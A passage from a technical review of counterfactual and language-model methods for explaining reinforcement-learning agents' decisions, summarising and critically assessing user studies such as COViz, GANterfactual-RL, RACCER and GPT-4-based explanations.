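Van der Waa and colleagues partly anticipated both limits. They note that a program can learn the model from experience, and that a Markov chain, which represents the possible futures and their probabilities, could replace the single trajectory. However, small errors in a learned model accumulate over a long simulation. Temporal Policy Decomposition avoids this problem because it needs no simulation.

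### Watching the alternative

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show on video what would have happened if the agent had chosen a different action. Their program, COViz, runs a trained driving agent in a highway simulator. At each step, it forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it follow its own policy for seven more steps. It then rewinds the simulator and continues with the action the agent preferred. In the video, the agent is a green car, and a red rectangle shows where the car would have been.

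This produces far more videos than anyone would watch, so the program ranks them by

$$\text{Im}(s_i) = \left|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

where *V* is the agent's estimate of the discounted reward still to come, and the two states are those it reaches *k* steps after the fact (*p*) and the foil (*q*). A large difference means that the foil would have left the agent much worse off, or better off.

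Amitai and colleagues tested COViz against reward decomposition, shown as a bar chart. They trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. Participants watched four scenes for each agent and judged which of two things it prioritized. Each participant saw one kind of explanation in the first study and all three kinds in the second.

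| Explanation | Correct, study 1 (115 people) | Correct, study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% | n/a |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% |

Combining the video and the bars was significantly better than using either alone, and the two didn't differ significantly from each other. They probably complement each other because the video shows where the car would end up and the bars show what the agent valued about it. Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation alone as better than guessing, which is hard to reconcile with their example question, since random guessing would get it right half the time.

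The combination helped people most, but in the second study 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last, while 28 ranked COViz first. One participant who ranked the combination last called it too confusing.

### Describing what influences each path

COViz leaves viewers to work out what was wrong with the alternative. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, put the difference into words and let the user propose the foil. While the agent learns, their program trains an additional model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward *c*:

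$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^{c}_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

The predictor receives only the rewards from its own source and ignores their sign. It learns from the agent's experience but does not influence the agent's actions.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point for falling down the stairs, and γ is 0.5, as it was for the predictors in the simpler of the two experiments. A step onto the stairs has an influence of 1, a step to a square next to them has 0.5, and a step to a square one further away has 0.25. Because the formula takes the maximum over the next actions, the influence is calculated as if the agent heads straight for the stairs. It therefore measures how near the stairs are rather than how likely the agent is to fall. Unlike the parts in reward decomposition, these influences don't add up to the agent's Q-value.

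When a user asks why the agent went down instead of up, the program simulates both paths to the end of the episode, which again requires a simulator or a model of the environment. It then averages each influence along each path and fills in a template: "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." In complicated environments, it reports only the strongest influences near the decision. The builder must separate the sources of reward and describe each one in words.

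Alabdulkarim and colleagues first tried this on 81 people, using a grid in which some coloured shapes were dangerous. Participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down, then saw the right answer and, in all but one group, received an explanation. The program rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, and the next two rounds tested whether they had learned which shapes to avoid.

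| Explanation | Both predictions correct | Used the kind of information shown |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 18 of 21 people (86%) | 71% |
| Average Q-value of each path | 14 of 21 (67%) | 28% |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 (63%) | 21% |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) | n/a |

The last column comes from participants' written reasons for their predictions. Only the advantage over no explanation was statistically significant. The experiential explanations also named the dangerous shape, which was what participants needed to know in the next round. A sentence such as "the blue squares are dangerous" might have worked just as well without a foil.

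The second study used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*, and 96 new participants. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that nobody could rely on knowing *Minecraft*. Stone looked like scissors, for example, and zombies looked like ducks. In the group with experiential explanations, correct predictions rose from 41 per cent before the explanation to 72 per cent afterwards. The group that saw the agent's value estimates stayed at 28 per cent, and the group without explanations fell from 38 to 34 per cent.

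In Crafter, 41 of the 96 written answers from the experiential group (43 per cent) relied on the explanation alone. The paper also describes this figure as a share of participants, but it is a share of answers. Many of the other answers combined the explanation with the participant's own ideas, and one participant decided that the ducks were evil robots. Another participant complained that the descriptions covered what the agent was doing but not necessarily why.

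Combining the influence predictors correctly predicted the agent's action 72 per cent of the time in the grid and 73 per cent in Crafter. In the grid, agreement rose above 90 per cent in states with strong influences. In Crafter, where the researchers trained the predictors differently, the combined values were within about 3 per cent of the agent's own on average, but an error that small can still reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal values.

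### What happens after the foil action?

All three methods have to decide how the agent continues once it has done what the user or the program proposed.

| Method | Who chooses the foil | How long it lasts | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | The user | Several steps, depending on the settings | Drifts back to its own policy |
| COViz | The program | One action | Follows its own policy for seven steps |
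| Experiential Explanations | The user | One action or a sequence | Follows its own policy to the end of the episode |

Suppose a delivery robot takes a ten-step route instead of a six-step route through a corridor, and a user asks why it didn't use the corridor. If the explanation program simulates one step into the corridor and then lets the robot follow its own policy, the robot turns back and needs twelve steps. The user would wrongly conclude that the corridor is slower. Simulating the whole corridor route would show that it is faster, or reveal whatever the robot was avoiding.

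Yet twelve steps is the right figure for explaining the robot's decision, because the robot compared Q-values, and the Q-value of a foil action is calculated as if the agent follows its own policy afterwards. This comparison shows what the agent would lose by changing one step. To test whether the user's plan is better, the agent has to follow that plan instead of returning to its policy. A one-step change can expose the mistake only if it is made in the right place. On the last square of the corridor, for example, going forward takes one step and turning back takes fifteen.

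A good action can also look bad if the agent returns to its policy afterward and doesn't know how to continue. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) steered an agent into unfamiliar parts of a four-room grid and then let its policy take over. An agent that started in one room during training typically failed when it started in another.

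Forcing a single action may show almost nothing if the agent can easily undo it. Amitai and colleagues first selected scenes with large gaps between Q-values, but the car returned to its original path so quickly that the two videos were nearly identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

Sometimes the alternative is better than what the agent did. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) compares ways of selecting runs to explain, including runs in which an agent swings up a two-jointed arm. For a run selected by a common measure based on Q-values, several alternatives were shorter than the agent's path. The paper treats this as a confusing explanation and favours a measure that selects runs with only worse alternatives. That is reasonable for showing the agent at its best, but a developer would learn more from the better alternatives.

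Other methods consider a whole sequence of actions. Saulières describes one by Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) in which the user proposes a sequence and the program shows that it fails to reach the goal, leads to an invalid state or has a higher cost than the agent's. In the method of Tsirtsis and colleagues (2021), the program itself searches for a sequence that improves the outcome and changes at most a set number of the agent's actions.

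A fixed sequence of actions can't react to events. A car forced to accelerate for seven steps may hit a lorry that any driver would have braked for, which the user presumably didn't intend. Partly for this reason, Van der Waa and colleagues gave the agent a bonus for following the user's proposal instead of forcing it to, so it can still depart from the proposal when another action is worth more.

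*TalkToAgent* gives users more ways to specify the alternative. Its test case is an agent that controls two pumps feeding four water tanks. A user can hold an action for a chosen period or ask for more cautious behaviour, which the program produces by smoothing the agent's actions. If the agent raises a pump from 4 volts to 8 and keeps it there, a smoothing factor of 0.5 gives 6 volts at the first step and 7 at the next. A user can also propose a different controller, such as one that switches the pumps on and off according to the water levels. The program simulates that controller from start to finish, so it compares two policies that can both respond to changes in the tanks.

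## What would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise?

The methods in the previous section change the action in a fixed situation. One can instead change the situation and see whether the agent acts differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler et al., 2023) gives an example from *Ms. Pac-Man*. The agent doesn't take the fastest path to a pill, and a viewer can't tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or hasn't recognised the path. On an altered screen without the ghost, the agent takes the fastest path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

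The altered screen is a counterfactual state. If an agent in state *s* picks action *a*, the counterfactual state for another action *a′* is the closest state in which it would pick *a′*:

$$s' = \arg\min_{x}\; d(s,x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(x) = a'$$

Here *d* measures the difference between two states, and choosing it is much of the difficulty. Saulières counts only five methods that explain actions with counterfactual states.

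### Four requirements that conflict

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The action changes | The scene is different, but the agent does the same as before |
| The change is small | A viewer can't tell which of many differences mattered |
| The state looks real | The scene breaks the rules of the game |
| The state can be reached | Nothing the agent does could lead there |

A program that pursues only the first two aims may produce a useless explanation. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, point out that a neural network can strongly favour the desired action after a change too faint to see, or in an image that is clearly not from the real game.

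A screen chosen from recordings is sure to be realistic, but even the closest match may be very different from the original. With 25 million recorded screens of Space Invaders, Olson and colleagues still sometimes got a match with many more or fewer aliens, or one from just after the game had restarted.

Two states can also look alike even when one is hard or impossible to reach from the other. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, show a chess position that closely resembles the original but can't be reached from it by legal moves. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describes a farmer who asks why the predicted tomato yield is low. "You should have planted beans" changes one feature, but the farmer chose the crop at the start of the season. "You should have watered more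 yesterday" is closer in time and reveals more about the prediction. Gajcin therefore also requires the change to be recent and the different outcome to be reasonably certain.

Whether a counterfactual state has to be reachable depends on its purpose. An owner who wants a robot to behave differently needs a state they can bring about. Someone who wants to know what the agent responds to can learn from removing a ghost, even if that never happens in the game. Gajcin would exclude states that could never occur in the agent's experience, because they don't represent its behaviour. This precaution is reasonable because a network may respond arbitrarily to a scene unlike anything in its training.

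### Redrawing the screen for another action

Olson and colleagues built the first program to generate counterfactual states for reinforcement-learning agents. It starts with a trained Atari agent and divides its neural network in two. The first part, *A*, turns the screen into a list of 256 numbers, *z*, and the second part, π, turns *z* into a probability for each action. The program then trains several networks of its own:

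1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. A discriminator tries to guess the agent's action probabilities from them, and the encoder learns to prevent this. The 16 numbers should therefore describe only what has no bearing on the action.
2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to rely on the probabilities for everything related to the action.
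3. A Wasserstein autoencoder, made up of an encoder *E*<sub>W</sub> and a decoder *D*<sub>W</sub>, translates *z* into 128 numbers and back. It arranges them so that small movements still give realistic values of *z*.

To produce a counterfactual state, the program keeps the 16 numbers and changes the action probabilities. Setting the desired action to 100 per cent could give poor images, because such probabilities may be unlike any that the agent produces. So the program searches among the 128 numbers for

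$$z_w^{*} = \arg\min_{z_w}\Big\{\lVert z_w - E_W(A(s))\rVert^2 + \log\big(1-\pi(D_W(z_w),a')\big)\Big\}$$

The first term keeps the result close to the original, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more likely. Raising that action's probability from 10 to 90 per cent lowers the second term by about 2.2, so the change reduces the total if it adds less than 2.2 to the squared distance. The generator then produces a screen from the new probabilities.

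The trade-off between realism and visible change depends on how much weight training gives to hiding the action from the discriminator. If the weight is too low, the generator hardly changes the screen, and if it is too high, the screens stop looking like the game.

In Seaquest, one counterfactual state adds an enemy on the left, which would make the agent turn around and fire. Another contains two submarines, although the player only ever has one and no state in the training data has two.

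### Can people use the images to spot a flawed agent?

Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning first rated the realism of Space Invaders screens from 1 to 6. Real screens averaged 4.97, generated screens 4.00, and screens from a stripped-down version of the program 1.93. The difference between real and generated screens was not statistically significant, but it was almost a full point, so the result does not show that they look the same.

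In the main study, 60 people had to decide which of two Space Invaders agents was malfunctioning. The flawed agent could not see its own ship but had learned to score about as well as the normal one. Participants answered once after watching a video of each agent, and again after studying ten explanations per agent. Each explanation showed the original screen, an altered screen and a picture highlighting the differences. Half of the participants saw altered screens that were generated, and the other half saw the nearest real screen in which the agent acted differently.

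| Explanation | Correct after the videos | Correct after the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated screens | 57% | 90% |
| Nearest real screens | 63% | 47% |

The fall in the second group was not statistically significant. Nobody in the first group had identified the specific flaw from the videos, but 60 per cent did after the explanations. The flawed agent's ship never moved in the generated screens, but it did in some of the real ones, and that movement hid the flaw.

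Before participants answered again, the program also summarized their observations in a chart of how often they had judged each agent to be paying attention to each object. Several participants said the chart led to their decision. Both groups saw a chart, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may explain some of the first group's improvement.

Huber and colleagues later tested the altered screens on these two agents and found that the screens produced the intended action only 17 to 18 per cent of the time. The test may have been too harsh, because the agents use four successive frames to detect movement and the test gave them four copies of one altered frame. Even so, the study supports a narrower conclusion than it might seem to, because people can find an object that an agent ignores by noticing that it never changes, even if the altered screens don't change the agent's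 action.

### Translating a screen from one action to another

Huber and colleagues treat the task as image translation. Existing programs could turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the background unchanged. GANterfactual-RL applies this method to screens grouped by the agent's action. All the screens on which the agent goes left form one domain, those on which it goes right form another, and the program translates a screen from the first to the second.

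The method needs only recordings of screens and the agent's choices, not access to the agent's network. To collect them, the researchers have the agent make 20 per cent of its moves at random, so that it reaches more varied situations. They then discard the random moves, remove duplicate screens and, for *Ms. Pac-Man*, include equal numbers of examples for each action.

Two networks then train against each other. The generator, *G*, receives a screen and a target action and draws a new screen. The discriminator judges whether a screen is real and which action the agent would take on it. The generator learns to make its screens pass as real and belong to the target action. A third part of the training discourages unnecessary changes:

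$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1\big]$$

The loss compares the original screen with a version translated to the new action and back. If the generator removes a barrier unrelated to the action, it will probably fail to restore the barrier when translating back, which increases the loss.

GANterfactual-RL produced the intended action on 46 to 70 per cent of screens, depending on the agent, compared with 17 to 28 per cent for the earlier program. It also changed fewer pixels and took about a hundredth of a second per image. The remaining failures may occur because the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator predicts will lead to the intended action, and that prediction can be wrong. Anyone who can run the agent can test each image on it and discard the failures.

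For the user study, Huber and colleagues trained three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents with different rewards, so that one pursued blue ghosts, one pursued power pills and one mainly stayed alive. Participants saw five screens per agent and chose the objects that mattered most to its strategy. Those without counterfactual states averaged 0.8 out of 3 points, those with the earlier program's images averaged 1.18, and those with GANterfactual-RL's images averaged 1.65.

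Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers excluded participants. Each group began with 30 people. All 30 remained in the group without counterfactuals, but only 23 remained in the GANterfactual-RL group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactual states, and this criterion could remove inattentive people only from the groups that were shown those states.

Recognising strategies did not help people choose between agents. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they picked the agent that would score more points or survive longer. The choice also requires knowledge of the environment. The cautious agent survived about 6,490 steps on average but scored 944 points, while the one that hunted blue ghosts survived 708 steps and scored 2,036. A participant who identified both strategies could still assume that the cautious agent would score more.

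Participants who saw the earlier program's images were significantly less satisfied than those who saw no counterfactuals (3.20 against 3.77 out of 5). The GANterfactual-RL group was, if anything, also less satisfied than the group without counterfactuals. Some participants complained about visual artefacts. In an example from Saulières, the agent supposedly moves left in a generated screen, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from it.

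### Searching only among states that can occur

A program can avoid impossible scenes by letting the environment produce them. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, start from the current state and try out sequences of actions in the environment until they reach a state in which the agent would take the desired action. RACCER scores each sequence on three things:

- how many actions it takes
- how likely the agent is to take those actions
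- how often the agent ends up choosing the desired action when chance events vary.

The second matters because an explanation can use a reachable state and still mislead readers about how the agent behaves. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door and prefers the blue key to the red one. The explanation "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" may be true, but it suggests a plan this agent would not follow.

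Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in a small grid world where the agent has to shoot a dragon and trees can block the shot. Every state RACCER produced was possible and led to the intended action. Of the states GANterfactual-RL produced, 76 per cent were possible and 58 per cent led to the intended action, though it was designed for images, not grids of this kind. RACCER found a counterfactual in only 75 per cent of cases. Most of its failures involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take, such as moving left when the dragon is always to the right. No reachable counterfactual exists for such an action, but a user may still want to know why the agent never takes it.

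In a study with 121 people, those who saw RACCER's states predicted the agent's action correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's. The RACCER group was no better at choosing between two agents with different preferences.

RACCER also answers a slightly different question, because its counterfactual states lie in the agent's future. Its answer to "why didn't the agent shoot?" is a situation in which the agent will shoot later. This helps someone waiting for the agent to shoot, but that situation may differ from the current one in several ways that have nothing to do with why the agent isn't shooting now.

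### Showing what the agent expected to see

Users generally can't retrain a robot, but they can often change its surroundings. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues use this idea and imagine a warehouse robot that ignores a pallet because of its colour. A user who learns the reason can change the pallet.

Their agent uses DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy partly in simulations run by that model. The world model predicts the next state from the current state and action, Pr(*s*<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>). The researchers add a reverse world model, which estimates the earlier state from the later state and the action, Pr(*s*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t+1</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>). They train it on the same recordings in reverse order, pairing each scene with the action that led to it.

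To explain a decision, the program works in three steps:

1. The user names the action they wanted.
2. The forward model predicts the scene that would have followed it.
3. The reverse model generates the scene that should have come before, given that action and its result.

The generated scene is meant to show what the world should have looked like for the agent to prefer the user's action. But if both models were perfect and each scene had only one possible predecessor, going one step forward and one step back would return the actual scene and explain nothing. The generated scene differs because the reverse model was trained only on the world as it was then, and it fills in what that world usually contained. A model trained on a wider range of scenes might reproduce the actual scene, leaving no explanation. None of the three steps checks whether the agent would choose the user's action in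 the generated scene.

The study deliberately limited each agent's experience by training it in a two-dimensional kitchen that never changed. The agents learned to make coffee from unusual ingredients, such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The researchers then tampered with the kitchen and recorded the agent failing or taking a detour. They randomly assigned 70 people to two groups. Both groups watched the video and saw four snapshots from it, one from the moment the agent left its best route and three chosen at random. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated image of what the agent expected beside each snapshot. Everyone had to identify the tampering by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

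| What the researchers did | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario. People with explanations were also more satisfied, trusted the agent more and reported less mental effort. They took about as long per scenario, 3.55 minutes compared with 3.68.

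These are large effects, but the comparison group had no picture of the kitchen before the tampering. The generated images showed roughly how it had looked, so participants who saw them could find the answer by comparing two pictures. An ordinary screenshot of the training kitchen might have worked just as well, and testing one would show whether the world model adds anything. Singh and colleagues suggest that the images could also help users correct an agent by changing its surroundings, but participants only diagnosed the problem.

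### From games to a bike-sharing system

A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour as conditions change. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applies counterfactual states to a simulated self-adaptive system modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. An agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations to prevent shortages. Each state has 38 features, such as the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station.

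One comparison tested three versions of RACCER against GANterfactual-RL, which was adapted to work with numbers instead of images. One version of RACCER uses the original tree search. The other two, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects sequences of actions. RACCER-Advance looks for changes in the agent's future, and RACCER-Rewind looks for changes in its past. All four methods found an explanation for 99 of 100 decisions.

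| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 0.001 seconds | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL needed more than half a day of training before its first explanation, and the other methods needed none. An operator who wants an immediate answer has to accept that almost one in five generated states is impossible, or filter those out. The filter would have to be stricter than the study's test, which checked only that bikes, loans and shortages stayed within each station's capacity, so a state could pass even if it added bikes to the system.

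More seriously, none of these changes is small. Even the tree search altered about 12 of the 38 features, and GANterfactual-RL altered about 26, so an operator would struggle to tell which changes mattered. The test was also lenient because any different action counted, which would include sending six bikes instead of five. Gajcin and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on users.

### When the reason lies in the past or the future

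A counterfactual state depends only on the agent's policy, which limits what it can explain. The can-collecting robot goes home when its battery is low, but would have kept searching if the battery had been high. Suppose one such robot goes home to avoid the penalty for needing a rescue, and another because its designer rewards it for recharging. If they act identically in every state, their counterfactual states are also identical and cannot show which reason applies. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not focus on the long-term effects of following a policy.

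Gajcin and Dusparic propose changing things other than the scene, such as the agent's goal or the importance it gives to speed and safety. If a robot taxi takes a long route, for example, the explanation might be that it is collecting another passenger and would have gone directly if its goal had been to drop off its current one. This would be a better answer than one that changes the street map. But it requires an agent with separate goals that a program can switch between, and most trained agents don't have these.

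An explanation can also change what the agent did earlier. After a crash, a counterfactual state might show that the car would have been safe in the left lane, even though another vehicle was blocking that lane. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) avoids this by searching for a different sequence of recent actions that would have prevented the crash. It found one for 89 per cent of crashes in a driving simulator. On average, the sequences changed 30 per cent of the last five actions, and they prevented the crash 85 per cent of the time when other cars behaved differently. Simpler methods that changed only one action prevented it 61 to 76 per cent of the time, so a more reliable remedy seems to require a larger change. However, in a study with 60 people, seeing these sequences did not help participants diagnose or correct crashes any better than seeing only which action to change.

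ACTER replays the past in a simulator. Without a simulator, a program has to predict the alternative with a learned model, and errors again accumulate. Singh and colleagues mostly avoid this by going only one step forward and one step back, but their method then can't find a cause many steps away.

*Look Back* (2026) trains agents using a counterfactual world model, which takes a recording of what happened and predicts how a different action would have changed it. The paper shows that this can be easier to learn than predicting the outcome from scratch when the environment is more complex than the actions. The same approach could also suit explanations, because people usually ask for them after the event, when a recording may already exist.

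## Can generated text make an explanation readable without expertise?

Readers have to work out for themselves what reward charts and altered game screens mean. A language model can state a meaning in words. It can report a quantity that a program has already calculated, as in "the agent expects 10 points at step 2", or infer a reason itself, as in "the agent went right because the coin there is worth more". Anyone who has the number can check the first sentence, but there is no number to check the second against. In the two-coin example, the inferred reason was false, because the agent was only following its rule for ties.

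### Putting expected rewards into words

Towers puts his charts of expected rewards into words by giving the language model GPT-4o the rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps and asking for a one-sentence summary. He chose a language model over fixed templates because it adapts more easily to a new game.

Without the one-sentence limit, GPT-4o was long-winded. It also tended to describe the many values near zero, which are mostly noise, until Towers told it to ignore them. He included two short examples because the answers weren't what he wanted without them. One example turns the list (0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0) into "The agent expects a reward of 4 in 5 timesteps".

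He compared three prompts that supply increasing amounts of environment knowledge. The last column paraphrases what GPT-4o wrote about one Breakout screen.

| Prompt | What it contains | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| No environment knowledge | The list of rewards and what the numbers mean | A reward of 0.27 at the third step, with only small rewards otherwise |
| Environment knowledge | Also what earns a reward in the game, and that an expected reward is a probability | Likely to break a brick in 3 steps, with high confidence |
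| Environment and observation knowledge | Also a picture of the current screen | Highly confident of breaking a brick in about 2 or 3 steps |

Towers concludes that the first prompt can already produce good summaries and that describing the reward function makes them simpler. Most people understand a reference to bricks more easily than the number 0.27, but the simpler summaries in this example are wrong. An expected reward of 0.27 means a 27 per cent chance of breaking a brick at that step, which is not high confidence, and the second prompt had explained how to read the number.

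The summaries can also get the timing wrong. For one Space Invaders screen, GPT-4o's three summaries predicted a hit after 2 steps, in 3 steps and at the next step, although all three were generated from the same list.

Some details in the summaries don't come from the list. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the summaries predicted that the agent would eat dots. Dots and ghosts both count as 1 in the agent's training, so the list can't show which the agent expects to eat. GPT-4o inferred the dots from the rest of the prompt. Such an inference is often a good guess, but it doesn't restate what the agent calculated.

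A reader of the second kind of summary doesn't need to know how to score in Breakout, because Towers put that information in the prompt, a form of builder's annotation. The gain in understanding may be small, since people given reward summaries identified an agent's goal 34.9 per cent of the time (Towers and colleagues), compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

### Asking a language model for the reason

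Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, leave the language model more to infer. Their method uses only the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes, not its network or rewards. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, had already taken this approach and let users ask follow-up questions, including what the agent would do if the situation changed.

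The main test is a search-and-rescue game on a grid, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The method has three steps:

1. A program trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. It also collects situations that the tree itself gets into and adds the agent's choices there to the training data. Otherwise, small mistakes could lead the tree into situations it never learned to handle.
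2. For the decision in question, the program follows the tree from the top to the chosen action and records every test along the way. This is the decision path.
3. The program turns the path into text and adds it to a prompt with the action, a description of the game, instructions for reading the path and some example explanations. The language model then writes the explanation.

Only the path and the action change from one decision to the next, so users don't have to write anything. But someone has to run the agent for the first step, since old recordings don't show what it would do in the situations the tree gets into.

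Suppose the engineer moves east. It may be exploring every room before it clears anything, or it may be on its way to some rubble. The language model can infer that the engineer is exploring if the path through the tree mostly tests whether rooms are unexplored, or that it is going to clear rubble if the path tests for rubble. The tests come from the tree, but the language model infers the purpose.

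The researchers used agents with hand-written strategies, so they knew the real reason for each action and could check whether such inferences were right. Their test doesn't show that the method works as well for a trained neural network when nobody knows the reasons for its actions.

GPT-4 wrote explanations from the decision path, from recorded examples of the agent's behaviour, or from neither, then used its own explanation to predict the agent's next action. Each percentage below is based on 20 cases. In the ambiguous situations, both strategies lead to the same action now but different actions later.

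| Strategy | Situation | Decision path | Recorded examples | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first | Goal several steps away | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue first | Goal reached by this action | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Rescue first | Ambiguous | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Explore first | Goal several steps away | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Explore first | Goal reached by this action | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Explore first | Ambiguous | 90% | 5% | 30% |

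When GPT-4 was not given the path in ambiguous situations, it tended to explain any action as part of a rescue, presumably inventing reasons based on what agents in a rescue game usually do. These explanations were right for agents that rescued first. For agents that explored first, GPT-4 never identified the strategy without the path, but did so 90 per cent of the time with it.

The path did badly in one case, when a rescuing agent was about to reach its goal. It covered the reasons for the agent's present action but not what the agent would do next, and GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly only 40 per cent of the time, less often than with no information about the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the current situation to the prompt.

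An explanation can also describe an agent's general behaviour correctly but get the details wrong. For exploring agents with a distant goal, GPT-4 named the right strategy 90 per cent of the time but the right goal only 25 per cent.

### Why readers missed the invented facts

Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 people. Participants watched an agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation, marked anything they thought was false or illogical, and predicted again. They saw GPT-4's two kinds of explanation, some written by a human expert, and some that only listed the tests on the decision path in words.

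The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with GPT-4's path-based explanations as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with the explanations from recorded examples, and 18 times as high as with the plain list of tests. These ratios suggest that people predicted less accurately with the list or the explanations from recorded examples than with no explanation. The odds did not differ significantly between GPT-4's path-based explanations and the expert's.

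The list stayed close to the calculation and contained nothing invented, but people couldn't use it. GPT-4's interpretation helped them, but they couldn't look it up in the tree.

Basing the text on the path greatly reduced the number of invented facts. Whether an explanation contained invented facts had no significant relationship with how well people predicted the agent's action, and it generally didn't affect which explanation they found more helpful. There was also no significant relationship between the statements people marked as false and the statements that were false. A study of 29 people could easily miss a modest effect, but it gives no reason to rely on readers to catch errors.

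The path-based explanations helped participants far more than those from recorded examples, but participants did not significantly prefer them. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that invented facts have to be prevented at the source. They also argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, like people's guesses about why a pet behaves as it does. That standard is fair for someone who wants to stay out of a robot's way, but too low for an accident investigator, who needs the actual cause.

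### Rewarding text that reveals the decision

One can train a language model to write better explanations instead of giving it better information. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng et al., 2025) does this with reinforcement learning. Its explanation model receives the preceding states, actions and rewards, but not the action it has to explain, so it can't just restate that action and make up a reason for it.

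Other language models read the explanation and estimate the probability of each possible action. The explanation earns more reward when they give the agent's actual action a higher probability. The program also rewards each sentence separately, by how much it changes that probability. Suppose the probability is 0.25 at the start, 0.40 after the first sentence, 0.85 after the second and 0.80 after the third. The sentences then earn 0.15, 0.45 and −0.05, so the model writing the explanation learns to write more sentences like the second.

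These readers stand in for people, whose judgements would cost too much to collect, and they make mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore train another network, called a rectified flow, to imitate the readers' scores and correct for noise in them. They assume that each score is a human score plus random noise with standard deviation σ<sub>r</sub>. If the flow starts from noise with standard deviation σ, the distance between its scores and the human ones is at most

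$$\varepsilon + L\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}\;|\sigma-\sigma_r|$$

Here ε is the error in imitating the readers, |𝒜| is the number of possible actions, and *L*, which is often about 1, measures how much the flow can magnify differences. Without the flow, the last term would be √|𝒜| × σ<sub>r</sub>, or 1.5 with nine actions and σ<sub>r</sub> = 0.5. Choosing σ = 0.4 reduces it to 0.3 if *L* is 1.

The correction requires a good estimate of the noise and assumes that the readers' errors are random. If the readers all tend to expect a rescue, as GPT-4 did, their errors are systematic and this guarantee doesn't apply.

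In battles from *StarCraft II*, GPT-4o correctly inferred the agent's action from the explanation 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.0 per cent when the researchers trained the explanation model directly on the readers' scores. Removing explicit mentions of the action lowered accuracy only from 76.4 to 74.3 per cent, so the explanations did more than name the action. The published tests with people cover maths problems, so they don't show whether the *StarCraft* explanations help anyone.

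An explanation can reveal the right action and still give the wrong reason. The two can-collecting robots behave identically, but one goes home to avoid needing a rescue and the other to earn a reward for recharging. The explanation "It is going home because it might need a rescue" would let a reader infer either robot's action, so it would earn the same reward for both, even though the reason is wrong for the second.

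The method does make one kind of failure easy to notice. The explanation model isn't given the agent's action, so its text may justify a different one. Someone who watches the robot drive away from home while reading why it should go home can tell that something is wrong without any technical knowledge.

### Summarising a whole policy

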